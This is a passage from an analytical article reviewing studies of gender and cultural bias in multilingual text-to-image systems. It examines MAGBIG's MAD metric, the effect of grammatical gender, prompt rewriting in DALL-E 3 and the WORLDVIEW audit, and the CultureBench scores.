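| Gender star | … eine\*r Buchhalter\*in | 1 | 150 |

The paper gives a total of 3,630 prompts, which apparently leaves out the 150 with the gender star.

The direct prompts use the generic masculine. The team translated them by machine. To keep the sentences uniform, the software found the longest opening shared by at least a third of the translations in a language and made every translation start with it. In the gendered languages, it also checked whether the occupation noun was masculine. If it wasn't, the software sampled 100 alternative translations and kept the most probable one with a masculine noun. One native speaker per language then corrected the results.

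The software had to sample alternative translations mostly for jobs like "maid", where the translation system tended to produce a feminine noun. This suggests that the masculine isn't really generic for such jobs. German speakers usually call a dental assistant "Zahnarzthelferin", so the masculine "Zahnarzthelfer" used in MAGBIG may well appear in a model's training data mainly in captions about men, whereas the English term applies to both men and women.

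The indirect prompts avoid naming the job, but some still contain masculine nouns. The German prompt for a dental assistant describes a person who assists "den Zahnarzt", a masculine noun for the dentist, and the French, Spanish and Italian versions also give the dentist a masculine article. These prompts also mention a second person, the dentist, whom the model might draw instead of the assistant. A few translation errors also remain. The Japanese prompt for an insurance agent uses the word for an insurance agency, so it literally describes a photo of a company's face.

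### From faces to a score

The FairFace classifier labelled each face as male or female, so the study does not cover people who are neither men nor women. The team checked the classifier's labels against people's judgements in a user study.

If p is the share of faces labelled female for one prompt, the mean absolute deviation, or MAD, is

MAD = average over prompts of |p − 0.5|

If 90 of 100 accountants are men, p is 0.10 and that prompt contributes 0.40. The score ranges from 0, when every prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, to 0.5, when every prompt gives only one gender.

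Even an unbiased model would not score exactly 0, because of chance. The share of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 0.05, and its average distance from one half is about 0.8 times that, or 0.04. Friedrich and colleagues use a wider random baseline, drawing shares from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a MAD of about 0.08. A model therefore has to be clearly skewed before its score stands out from the baseline.

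MAD measures the strength of a skew and ignores its direction, so a prompt that gives 90% men and one that gives 90% women both contribute 0.40. This helps detect stereotypes, since male engineers and female nurses can't cancel each other out, but MAD alone can't show whether a masculine noun shifts the images toward men.

### Skewed in every language

All five models had MAD scores far above the random baseline in every language they support. The skew for occupations was weaker in AltDiffusion than in the other models, and adjective prompts gave less skewed results than occupation prompts. The skew also varied by language. In MultiFusion, for example, Spanish prompts gave a substantially higher MAD than French ones, although both languages have gendered nouns and the prompts used the masculine in both. But switching language didn't always change the results much, as "accountant" produced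 mostly White men in all five European languages.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the bias varies without a clear link to grammatical gender. Chinese and Korean support part of this, because models were skewed there too and grammar can't be the reason. But MAD is poorly suited to showing whether masculine nouns have an effect in the other languages. Consider two jobs with invented numbers:

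| | Share of men, English prompt | Share of men, masculine noun |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10% | 30% |
| Engineer | 70% | 90% |
| MAD | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The masculine noun raises the share of men by 20 percentage points for both jobs. This makes the images of nurses more balanced and those of engineers less balanced, so the average score stays the same. Grammar could therefore have a large effect in every gendered language without changing MAD.

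The signed average, p − 0.5 without the absolute value, would reveal such a shift. Friedrich and colleagues calculated it for MultiFusion and AltDiffusion but left out the detailed results because an average of zero could be mistaken for fairness. They do mention that it was nearly always around zero, which suggests that masculine nouns didn't shift these two models much overall. They also found that women were usually the majority in fewer than half of the occupations, for both direct and indirect prompts. Together, these results suggest that many jobs leaned somewhat towards men and a smaller number leaned more strongly towards women.

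The adjective prompts, such as "a sensitive person" and "an ambitious person", allow a cleaner comparison because they contain no occupation noun in any language. The word for "person" is feminine in German, French, Spanish and Italian and masculine in Arabic. If grammatical gender had a strong effect, these prompts should produce more women in the four European languages and more men in Arabic, whereas masculine job titles should produce more men in the European languages. Reporting the direction of the skew separately for each language would test this well.

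The striking examples that Friedrich and colleagues show are weak evidence. Using six seeds, AltDiffusion drew six ambitious women when prompted in German and six ambitious men when prompted in Japanese. But it wasn't trained on German, and if men and women were equally likely, all six images would show the same gender about once in 32 tries. With 170 direct and adjective prompts in nine languages, chance alone would produce nearly 50 such sets.

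### Nouns that have only one gender

"Doktor" has a feminine counterpart, so choosing the masculine form can itself suggest a man. Other nouns have only one grammatical gender. The French word for a sentry, "sentinelle", is feminine even when the sentry is a man. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) collected 200 such nouns from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They chose nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as feminine words for guards and masculine words for ideas that people associate with women.

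The researchers put each noun into four sentence templates, translated the prompts into English and Chinese for comparison, and generated 28,800 images with DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro. Three vision-language models classified the gender of the person in each image. The researchers accepted a label if at least two models gave it, and left out images without a clear man or woman.

The masculine nouns produced men in about 73% of the images, compared with 22% for their English equivalents. The difference was statistically significant for all 15 combinations of language and model. Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect. They produced women in 38% of images, and the paper's abstract gives 28% for English. The detailed results average about 35% for English, which agrees with the gain of 3.0 percentage points that the paper reports elsewhere. Averaging those results over the five languages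 shows how much the models differed:

| Model | Men, for masculine nouns: English → gendered language | Women, for feminine nouns: English → gendered language |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 14% → 82% | 22% → 36% |
| Ideogram v3 | 14% → 68% | 32% → 42% |
| DALL-E 3 | 40% → 71% | 49% → 35% |

Feminine nouns made DALL-E 3 draw fewer women. This result is hard to interpret because the model rewrites prompts in English whatever their original language, according to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026). Its image generator may therefore never have received the feminine nouns.

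Saeed and colleagues attribute the weak feminine effect partly to efforts to reduce bias in English, which may have raised the share of women that English prompts produce. Feminine nouns raised the share of women by 18 percentage points compared with Chinese, where developers have probably done less of this work. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't prove this explanation.

The contrast between 73% and 22% probably overstates the effect of grammatical gender alone, partly because the translations don't always mean the same thing. The English word "gossip" can mean a person who gossips, but the French "commérage" and the German "Tratsch" refer only to the talk. "Tomboy" means a girl, but the study's German translation, "Wildfang", can mean any wild child. So the English prompts sometimes specify a woman or girl where the other language doesn't. Comparing nouns within the same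 category, such as occupations, still gave large differences, but it doesn't correct for mismatched translations.

The noun is also not the only gendered word in the prompts. The French template uses "un seul" or "une seule" (a single) and "engagé" or "engagée" (engaged), so each prompt repeats the gender several times. Both versions end with the masculine "un humain", which may have weakened the feminine prompts. The experiment therefore tests the grammar of a whole sentence more than the noun's gender. The effect is still relevant to users because they write whole sentences. A difference of 51 points is also unlikely to come entirely from faulty translations.

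This makes the masculine noun a serious alternative explanation for differences between English and German job prompts, but it doesn't explain why MultiFusion's results differ between Spanish and French.

### Can neutral wording help?

MAGBIG's indirect prompts lowered MAD on average, with the greatest improvement for French and for AltDiffusion, but the scores stayed well above the random baseline. This suggests that the noun is only part of the problem. In MultiFusion, the difference between direct and indirect prompts was statistically significant for French, German and Italian, but not for English (p = 0.055) or Spanish (p = 0.12). In AltDiffusion, it was significant in every language except Chinese (p = 0.62).

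Results for English, Japanese and Korean also improved in AltDiffusion, although their direct prompts contain no masculine noun to remove. The description must therefore help in some other way, perhaps because "a person who manages finances" evokes a stereotype less strongly than the job title.

The indirect prompts gave lower scores, but they more often produced a scene of someone working than a portrait, so collecting 100 faces took more attempts.

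| Model | Attempts per 100 faces, direct | Attempts per 100 faces, indirect |
|---|---|---|
| MultiFusion | 109 | 122 |
| AltDiffusion | 108 | 114 |
| Lumina | 100 | 105 |
| MuLan | 105 | 118 |
| CogView | 100 | 106 |

The pictures also matched the job title slightly less closely, as measured by the similarity between their CLIP vectors and that of the direct prompt. This comparison favours the direct prompts because it scores both sets of pictures against a text that only one set was made from. If CLIP associates "nurse" with women, that alone may also lower the score of a more balanced set of nurses.

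Some of the improvement in MAD could come from poorer pictures. Faces in a busy scene are smaller and may be harder to classify, and random classification errors pull every measured share towards 50%. If the classifier got 10% of men and 10% of women wrong, a true share of 90% men would appear as 82%, and the prompt's contribution to MAD would fall from 0.40 to 0.32.

A low MAD can be misleading when a model wasn't trained on the language of the prompt. In such languages, MAD was close to the random baseline, but the pictures had little to do with the prompts. MultiFusion, for example, did not properly interpret Japanese and Arabic requests for a pilot. In some of these languages, a model needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces, and the team gave up on a language when five occupations each took more than 1,000 attempts. A model that doesn't recognise the word for "nurse" can't apply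 the stereotype about nurses, so by MAD alone it would look fairer than one that understands the prompt.

The German gender star did slightly better than either the direct or the indirect prompts, mainly by making the people look female. It could turn a male lawyer into a female one, but it usually didn't turn a woman into a man. Women were the majority in more occupations than with the other neutral prompts.

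This is unsurprising given the spelling. The encoder receives "Jurist\*in" as "Juristin" with an extra token for the star, which Friedrich and colleagues think has little influence. The article has the same problem, so without its stars "eine\*r Buchhalter\*in" spells "einer Buchhalterin", the words for a female accountant. Some writers use "eines\*r" instead, which keeps the masculine article, but the team chose the shorter form. Because the images for most jobs lean towards men, a push towards women reduces the average skew, but it makes the images less balanced for jobs that models already associate with women. Friedrich and colleagues suggest teaching tokenizers a single token for "\*in", which might let models learn it as a neutral ending.

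Prompts that specify gender work much better. Feminine nouns produced almost only women in every language, and AltDiffusion could draw a "female firefighter" and a "male nurse". The models can therefore show either gender in these jobs, and the stereotype appears when the prompt doesn't specify one.

Fair Diffusion, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2023, makes that choice outside the prompt. It steers the image generator towards one gender or the other while it generates the picture, so an operator can set the proportions in advance. Friedrich and colleagues found it substantially more effective than neutral wording with multilingual models, but they give no figures for the comparison. Fair Diffusion requires control over the image generator, which most users of a commercial service don't have.

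### Magnified compared with what?

The paper's title says that multilingual image generation "magnifies" gender stereotypes. The Technical University of Munich's press release, *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), also says that the models amplify biases as well as reflecting them. Showing this would require comparing the models' images with their training data. A model that draws 90% of nurses as women has exaggerated the imbalance if 70% of the nurses in its training data were women, but reduced it if 95% were. MAGBIG gives the model a score of 0.40 in both cases.

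The benchmark measures distance from an equal split, so it can show that pictures are strongly skewed but not that the model made the skew worse. When Friedrich and colleagues describe amplification directly, they are comparing languages. In MultiFusion, Spanish prompts produce more skewed pictures than French ones.

Other researchers have measured amplification against training data, though only in English. Saeed and colleagues report that Seshadri and colleagues found Stable Diffusion increased the gender imbalance in occupations by 12.57% relative to its training images. The increase fell to 4.35% when they allowed for differences between the training captions and the test prompts. A similar study for German or Arabic would need to count the men and women shown in each job in images captioned in that language.

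Friedrich and colleagues present the 50% norm as one reasonable choice among several. A model used all over the world has no single workforce to match, and a fixed norm makes languages easy to compare. Using real proportions instead would give different results. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five models with German employment statistics and found no general exaggeration. Four of the five drew a smaller share of men in technical jobs than in the statistics.

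### English and German in newer models

Klassert and colleagues came closest to replicating MAGBIG on newer models. They used its prompts in English and German, added prompts for groups of people, and generated four images per prompt with DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5, for a total of 21,140 images.

DALL-E 3 had the lowest combined MAD for gender, 0.195, while Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.381. These scores are not directly comparable with MAGBIG's, because four images make the measure much noisier than a hundred. In four tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from one half by about 0.19 on average. If Klassert and colleagues scored each prompt separately, DALL-E 3 did almost as well as a fair coin on prompts for one person. They nevertheless compare the models with the same kind of random baseline as MAGBIG, about 0.08, and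 report that no model scored that low. Scores for group prompts are less noisy because the images show more faces.

They found no significant difference in MAD between English and German, though DALL-E 3 scored lower in both. The share of men drawn for the direct prompts did differ. Playground drew about 70% men for English, clearly more than the other models, but Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 both drew more than 80% men for German. This looks like the blind spot in the invented example, where a masculine noun shifts the pictures towards men but MAD hardly changes.

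Klassert and colleagues' results by type of job seem to show the opposite. In construction and maintenance, women made up 14% of the faces for English prompts and 30% for German ones, which they interpret as less bias in German. But their German set also includes explicitly feminine prompts, and they don't say whether these count towards the 30%. If a fifth of the German faces came from such prompts and were all women, women would make up only about 12% of the rest, and the explicitly feminine prompts would account for the entire apparent improvement.

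Other recent models also stereotype particular jobs, and a model can do so even if it draws men and women about equally often overall. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined how six models, including Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 2.1, depict hospital professions. Every model drew all its nurses as women and most of its surgeons as men. For most roles, FLUX.1-dev leaned towards women, as it did in Klassert and colleagues' study, while Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL leaned strongly towards men.

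Klassert and colleagues also used FairFace to estimate the ethnicity of the people in their pictures, which MAGBIG didn't measure. None of the prompts mention ethnicity, and German grammar doesn't mark it.

| Model | White faces, English prompts | White faces, German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
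| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

In Stable Diffusion 3, German prompts nearly eliminated non-White faces, cutting the share of Asian faces from 16% to 2% and that of Black faces from 8% to 0.5%. A few mistranslated job titles can't explain such a large change, and masculine nouns would not explain a change in ethnicity. One would expect this result if the model treated German as a cue for White people. The classifier's four groups (White, Black, Asian and Indian) are crude, since it must assign a face that looks Turkish or Latin American to one of them, but it uses the same groups for both languages. DALL-E 3, which translates prompts into English before generating images, changed by only three percentage points.

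## Translation and rewriting before the image is made

Translating every prompt into English, as DALL-E 3 does, doesn't necessarily remove the cultural cue, because the language model that translates the prompt also processes the original. If the model adds detail, it can insert a guess about the user's culture, for example by turning a Burmese prompt for "a man" into "a Burmese man". The image generator should then draw a Burmese man. Retraining its text encoder to treat translations alike wouldn't help, because the English prompt now specifies the ethnicity.

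### A Burmese man in an English prompt

Shortly after OpenAI released DALL-E 3, Jun tested it for *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*. She requested "an image of a man", "an image of a woman" and "an image of a person" in English, Korean, Mandarin, Burmese, Armenian and Zulu, using GPT-4 for the translations. She used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, which rewrote each request as four different prompts and generated one image from each. She collected 20 images for each request in each language, 360 in all, and analysed the rewritten prompts, which ChatGPT saved as the file names.

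Every rewritten prompt was in English. None of the originals mentioned ethnicity or age, but 66% of the rewritten prompts specified an ethnicity and 58% an age. When Jun asked for "a person", the rewritten prompt specified a woman 40% of the time and a man 35% of the time.

The prompt's original language influenced which ethnicity appeared. Burmese prompts often became English prompts about a Burmese person. Zulu prompts led to an African person more than half the time, compared with about 20% for English prompts. Korean prompts never led to a mention of a Korean person, though they may have led to a broader label such as "Asian".

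The 20% for English shows that an added ethnicity isn't in itself evidence that the prompt's language influenced the rewriting. According to Jun, OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3 lists more diverse descriptions of people as one purpose of the rewriting, because the model otherwise tended to draw young white women. The evidence that language has an effect is the difference between Zulu and English, which is large for a sample of 60 rewritten prompts per language. But those 60 came from only about 15 requests, and the four versions of each request may resemble one another or differ on purpose.

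Jun gives no count for Burmese in her text. She warns that the results might not hold for long because OpenAI changed the product so often. She suggests the system may pass the prompt's language to the rewriting step as extra information, though it may not need to, since a language model can recognise Burmese from the text itself.

### A larger audit of the revised text

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues examined prompt revision on a much larger scale in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 English prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room" or "a lawyer". The prompts cover 14 subjects, including housing, religion, politics and fashion, with 20 prompts for each.

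These 280 prompts name no country and serve as the baseline. The team also machine-translated them into 14 other languages, had native speakers check the translations, and added a place to each prompt, as in the Italian for "a living room in Italy". Other English versions name the United States, the United Kingdom, India or Australia. There are 31 pairs of language and place, since both languages and places can appear in more than one pair. With the baseline, that makes 280 + 31 × 280 = 8,960 prompts.

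The team sent all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. For GPT-Image-1.5, they could choose the model that revises the prompts, and they picked the small gpt-5.4-nano to save money. A larger model might behave differently. DALL-E 3 refused 152 of the prompts, mostly political ones about places such as China, Taiwan, Ukraine and Russia.

DALL-E 3 and Imagen returned every revised prompt in English, but GPT-Image returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in other languages. The researchers translated these into English for the analysis.

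Some of the additions specify ethnicity or national scenery. For the baseline prompt "a family", DALL-E 3's reviser described a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", written in Arabic, it described someone of Egyptian descent running along the Nile with the pyramids behind them. For a lawyer in Finland, GPT-Image's reviser added a street of snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag.

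### Markedness and flattening

The audit's first measure is the Contextual Markedness Score, or CMS. It compares the revised prompt for a place with the revised prompt for the same situation in the baseline:

CMS = 1 − cos(baseline revision, revision for the place)

A sentence encoder turns each revised text into a vector. The team scores each pair of texts as one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, then averages the scores over all the situations. If the revisions of "a lawyer" and "a lawyer in Finland" had a similarity of 0.55, that pair would score 0.45. A second pair with a similarity of 0.65 would score 0.35, giving Finland an average of 0.40.

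A high CMS isn't necessarily a fault, since a picture of a Finnish living room should differ from a default one. The Cultural Flattening Score, or CFS, therefore tests whether the reviser keeps using the same few words for a place, whatever the prompt is about. It looks only at words that the reviser added, leaving out names of places and nationalities. Each word gets a TF-IDF score, which is high if the word is common in the additions for one language and place but rare in those for others. Then

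CFS = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of distinct added words whose TF-IDF score exceeds a threshold set at the 75th percentile for each system. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the ten highest-scoring words.

Suppose the reviser adds 40 different words to five prompts about Finland, and 8 of those words exceed the threshold. Prevalence is 8/40 = 0.20. For spread, this example uses the top two words, "snow" and "pine", instead of the top ten. If four of the five revised prompts contain at least one of them, spread is 4/5 = 0.80 and CFS is (0.20 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.50.

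Urman and colleagues argue that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening. They say they chose the arithmetic mean to penalize an imbalance between the two, but an arithmetic mean lets a high value on one offset a low value on the other. A place with 0.45 on both would get a CFS of 0.45, below the 0.50 in the example. With a geometric mean, that place would still score 0.45, but the example would fall to 0.40.

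### Snow, thobes and sombreros

The United States had the lowest markedness score (CMS) in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, with 0.24 to 0.35, and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest score, up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. The three systems' rankings were moderately similar (Kendall's tau of 0.57 to 0.67, where 1 means the same ranking).

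Part of every score reflects random variation in the revisions, not culture. According to *Prompt transformation*, Microsoft's documentation for DALL-E 3 on its cloud service, revision isn't deterministic, so even two revisions of the same baseline prompt would usually differ. The US score may consist largely of this variation. The team collected up to five DALL-E 3 revisions per prompt but used only the first in this analysis. Comparing two revisions of each baseline prompt would show how low a CMS can realistically go. The US and UK prompts also had the advantage of being in English, like the baseline.

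The places ranked differently on flattening. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest, with a maximum of 0.55 for Finland in Swedish on GPT-Image. Only 15–22% of the words added for these places were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77–96% of the prompts. Their high scores therefore come from how widely these words were spread across prompts. The list for Finland includes "nordic", "northern" and "scandinavian", which add little to the country's name. The team deliberately kept such regional labels because they indicate how the reviser classifies a place.

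"Snow", "pine" and "forest" were among the ten most distinctive words for Finland in all three systems. Distinctive words for Saudi Arabia in all three included "desert" and "thobe", a long robe. For Mexico, the top ten for DALL-E 3 and Imagen included "sombrero" and "mariachi", while GPT-Image's included "tacos", "cactus", and "papel" and "picado", the words for cut-paper decorations.

Thobes and snow become stereotypes when they appear regardless of a prompt's subject, even though thobes are ordinary clothing for many Saudi men and Finland has plenty of snow. The team reports, for example, winter imagery for Finnish prompts about advertising and politics.

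### Original and revised prompts in the same image model

If a commercial system produces a picture of Australia with a kangaroo, the kangaroo may come from the revised prompt or from the image generator. To tell which, the team gave the original and revised versions of prompts revised for GPT-Image to two open models that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning (a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL) and FLUX.2-dev, and kept all other settings the same. They used only the English prompts because Holtermann and colleagues had shown that a prompt's language can change the picture.

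A vision-language model then described every image. The table shows how often some words appeared in the descriptions of FLUX.2's images.

| Place named | Word | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
| Australia | opus | 1.8% | 11.0% |
| India | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |
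| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

"Opus" almost certainly refers to the Sydney Opera House, since software that reduces words to their dictionary forms can treat "opera" as the Latin plural of "opus". SDXL showed similar changes for the UK and Australia. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and the revision added further cultural markers such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

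This is good evidence that revised text can put stereotypes into pictures. The team's summary scores are less convincing. Median CMS, calculated from the image descriptions, rose in both models for all four places, although the rise for India in SDXL wasn't significant. But in FLUX.2 the typical rise was largest for the United States, whose prompts gained little distinctive vocabulary. Longer, more detailed prompts may make pictures differ more, whether or not the details are cultural.

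One of the flattening scores for these images is 1.29, so the scores also can't be means of two proportions. The team apparently added prevalence and spread without dividing by two. The halved scores still rise on average, from about 0.37 to 0.43 in SDXL and from 0.42 to 0.49 in FLUX.2. However, the published values aren't comparable with those for the revised prompts.

The reviser does not account for everything distinctive in the commercial systems' pictures. On average, between 33% and 46% of the most distinctive words in the descriptions of those pictures were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts.

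### Country or language?

WORLDVIEW is seriously limited as evidence about language because every non-English prompt also names a place. The Finnish prompt asks for a lawyer in Finland, so the snow may come from the word "Finland" rather than from the use of Finnish. There is no Finnish prompt for just "a lawyer" to separate the two effects.

Naming a nationality can by itself have a strong effect on the image. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview for images of people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities. Of the 2,060 images, 28.4% showed traditional clothing, some of it impractical for the activity.

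Some pairs in WORLDVIEW name the same place in different languages, and others name different places in the same language. The next table shows how many of the ten most distinctive added words each pair shares, using the lists Urman and colleagues published.

| Pair | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same place, different language** | | | |
| Finland: Finnish and Swedish | 9 | 9 | 9 |
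| Switzerland: French and German | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| India: English and Hindi | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Morocco: Arabic and French | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Ukraine: Russian and Ukrainian | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| **Same language, different place** | | | |
| Swedish: Finland and Sweden | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| French: France and Switzerland | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| German: Germany and Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Russian: Russia and Ukraine | 2 | 2 | 1 |

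The revisers in DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image use much the same northern vocabulary for Finland and Sweden. Finnish and Swedish prompts about Finland match closely, but Swedish prompts about Sweden match almost as well, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether the place or the language determines the added words. The Swiss comparison is clearer. A French prompt about Switzerland gets the same Alps and chalets as a German one, and almost none of the baguettes and vineyards added to a French prompt about France. When a prompt names a place, the place seems to determine most of the added words, with little influence from the language.

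GPT-Image has the lowest overlap for four of the five places. It often revises a prompt in its original language, which may give the language more influence. Translating these revisions could also explain some of the difference, especially for Morocco, where one model translated the Arabic revisions and another translated the French ones. One of the distinctive words for Finland, "henkil", is a leftover fragment of the Finnish word for "person".

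The team removed names of countries and nationalities from the lists, which limits what these counts can show about ethnicity. An addition like "Burmese man" would contribute only the word "man". The lists can show that the reviser describes people as wearing kurtas, but not how often it assigns them a nationality.

The paper's appendix tries to separate language from revision directly, using Switzerland. The team gave SDXL and FLUX.2 three versions of the 280 prompts:

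1. a German, French or Italian translation
2. English with "in Switzerland" added
3. GPT-Image's revision of that English prompt

The translated and English prompts are meant to differ only in language, so the translations presumably named Switzerland too. The English prompt and its revised version differ only by the revision. For each comparison, the team reports a median distance based on descriptions of the images.

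| Comparison | SDXL | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt and its revision | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Translated prompt and revised English prompt | 0.85–0.89 | 0.71–0.75 |

The team concludes that revision adds to the effect of language, but the paper gives no distance for language alone, and cosine distances can't simply be added. The distance is slightly larger when both language and revision change than when only revision does, which is closer to the reverse of the team's claim. The words associated with each change are more informative than the distances. Revision brought in "lederhosen" and "fondue", while the change of language was associated with "billboard", "shrine" and "stovetop". The last three don't look like Swiss stereotypes, and some may come from images that didn't match the meaning of the translated prompt, since the team didn't filter those out.

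The case study also doesn't test how language affects GPT-Image's prompt reviser, the step that Jun's results put in question. The reviser received only the English version, so the experiment shows only how language affects the image models. Testing the reviser would require giving it neutral prompts in several languages, with no place named, and counting the ethnicities in the revised text. Jun did this on a small scale. WORLDVIEW's 280 baseline prompts would allow a much larger version, and most would only need the place name removed from their existing translations.

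### What providers document

Companies are already retiring the systems in the audit. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on its cloud service in March 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* scheduled OpenAI's own shutdown of the model for 12 May 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-Image-1.5 on 1 December 2026. Google planned to close all Imagen models as early as August 2026, according to *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide from Firebase, its platform for app developers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of GPT-Image-2.6 on 4 November 2026, too late for any of these studies to include it.

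When a developer uses OpenAI's current image generation tool, the main language model still automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance", and the service returns the revised text in a separate field. The tool's documentation doesn't mention translation or what happens to a prompt's language. On Microsoft's service, developers could read DALL-E 3's revised prompts but couldn't turn revision off. The stated purposes of revision included more diverse images and blocking requests for disallowed content, such as pictures of public figures.

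Google gave developers more control by letting them turn off Imagen's rewriter, a setting described in Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Google Cloud listed the audited version of Imagen 4 among the models that had the rewriter on by default. Urman and colleagues describe Imagen's revision as outside their control, which is one reason they used GPT-Image's revised prompts in other companies' image models. It should have been possible, at least on Google's cloud platform, to test the actual product by running Imagen with and without its own rewriter.

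Google Cloud's *Set text prompt language* describes translation as a separate option. With automatic detection on, Imagen translates prompts in supported languages into English and uses prompts in any other language verbatim, which "might result in unexpected output". Google lists English, Spanish, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Chinese as supported. WORLDVIEW's revised prompts came back in English even when the originals were in Finnish, Arabic or Hungarian, which are not on that list, so the rewriter was probably translating too.

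Outside researchers can study how companies revise prompts only while the companies let them see the revised versions. The team had planned to include xAI, but around March 2026 the company's service began returning an empty field instead of the revised prompt.

### Translating everything into English

An accurate, literal English translation removes the prompt's original language as a cue. If the image generator receives "a photo of a person" whether the user wrote in Finnish, Hindi or English, it will produce the same image from the same seed. This works only if no later step in the system receives the original prompt. A service that translates and expands a prompt in one step, as DALL-E 3 appeared to do for Jun, may add an explicit ethnicity based on the prompt's language. Translating first and passing only the English text to the model that expands it would prevent most of this.

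The result is equal treatment across languages, but every prompt gets the defaults of an English one. In WORLDVIEW, prompts about the United States stayed closest to the English baseline, which suggests that a system's default is nearer to American surroundings than to Egyptian or Finnish ones. This evidence is imperfect because the US prompts and the baseline share a language. A Finnish user who gets an American-looking kitchen can ask for one in Finland, but the new image will probably show snow outside the window.

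Translation can also discard part of what the user meant. If a German user asks for a "Doktorin", a female doctor, and the translator returns "doctor", the prompt no longer specifies a woman. In the University of Amsterdam's *An inclusive AI image generator for non-English speakers* (2026), Cees Snoek, one of the researchers behind NeoBabel, argues that translation loses nuances of language and culture because many words have no good English equivalent. NeoBabel generates images directly from prompts in six languages. The university reports that it clearly outperforms competitors in the five other than English, though this is the developers' own assessment.

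Translation can also introduce outright errors, like those Saxon and colleagues found in translations of single nouns. An image generator that never receives the original prompt can't correct these errors. Translation helps least with languages that the translating model handles very poorly, such as Santali in the case of DALL-E 3.

Users who read English could catch some of these problems if they saw the English text before the image was made. Google's console for Imagen offered a similar feature for rewriting. A user could press a button to expand a prompt, then read and edit the new version before generating the picture. Someone who wrote in Burmese could then choose whether to keep the word "Burmese" in the English text.

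## Tests in which the language changes little

Most studies so far found that a prompt's language changes the picture more than it should, but two found a weak effect. Shi and colleagues wanted pictures that reflect the culture of the prompt's language, but mostly got generic ones. They released their work in November 2025 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Lyu and colleagues tested newer systems and found that switching from English to Chinese barely changed the social values that the pictures imply.

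### Fifteen languages and sixteen answers

Shi and colleagues built the CultureBench benchmark from 7,932 photographs, which they collected by searching the web for each of fifteen cultures. Each photograph has two captions in the local language (Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai, Turkish or Ukrainian). One caption names the culture, as in "Russian-style silver enamel carved storage jar", and the other, labelled "noun-only", leaves it out. About a fifth of the samples form the test set.

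The team used the noun-only captions as prompts and scored the pictures with a test called CultureVQA. Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, receive each picture without the prompt and classify it as one of the fifteen cultures or "unrecognisable". The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing among the sixteen options would score about 6%.

| Model | CultureVQA score, noun-only prompts |
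|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 9.36 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.83 |
| Show-o2 | 16.43 |
| PEA-Diffusion | 21.65 |
| AltDiffusion | 23.05 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 25.13 |

PEA-Diffusion adds a small adapter to an existing image generator so that it accepts languages other than English.

These scores are low, but they don't mean that the language had no effect. Suppose a model ignored the language completely and the prompts for all fifteen cultures described the same kinds of things. Its pictures would then receive the same mix of labels whatever the language. If q(k) is the share of pictures labelled with culture k, and each culture has equally many prompts, then

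accuracy = [q(1) + … + q(15)] / 15

The shares can't add up to more than 1, so the accuracy can't exceed 1/15, or 6.7%. AltDiffusion and Stable Diffusion 3.5 score more than three times that.

Some of the excess may come from what the prompts describe, because each caption belongs to a photograph from one culture. Shi and colleagues print a Chinese noun-only caption that still mentions classical pavilions with upturned eaves, which would look Chinese whatever language the prompt was in. Translating the noun-only captions into English and scoring the resulting images would show how much the content contributes, but the published results don't include this comparison.

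The paper's claim that the pictures are often "English-biased" rests on example pictures. The scores also can't support it, because the answer list has no option for the United States or Britain. A picture of an American kitchen therefore counts as wrong, just like a picture that doesn't suggest any particular country.

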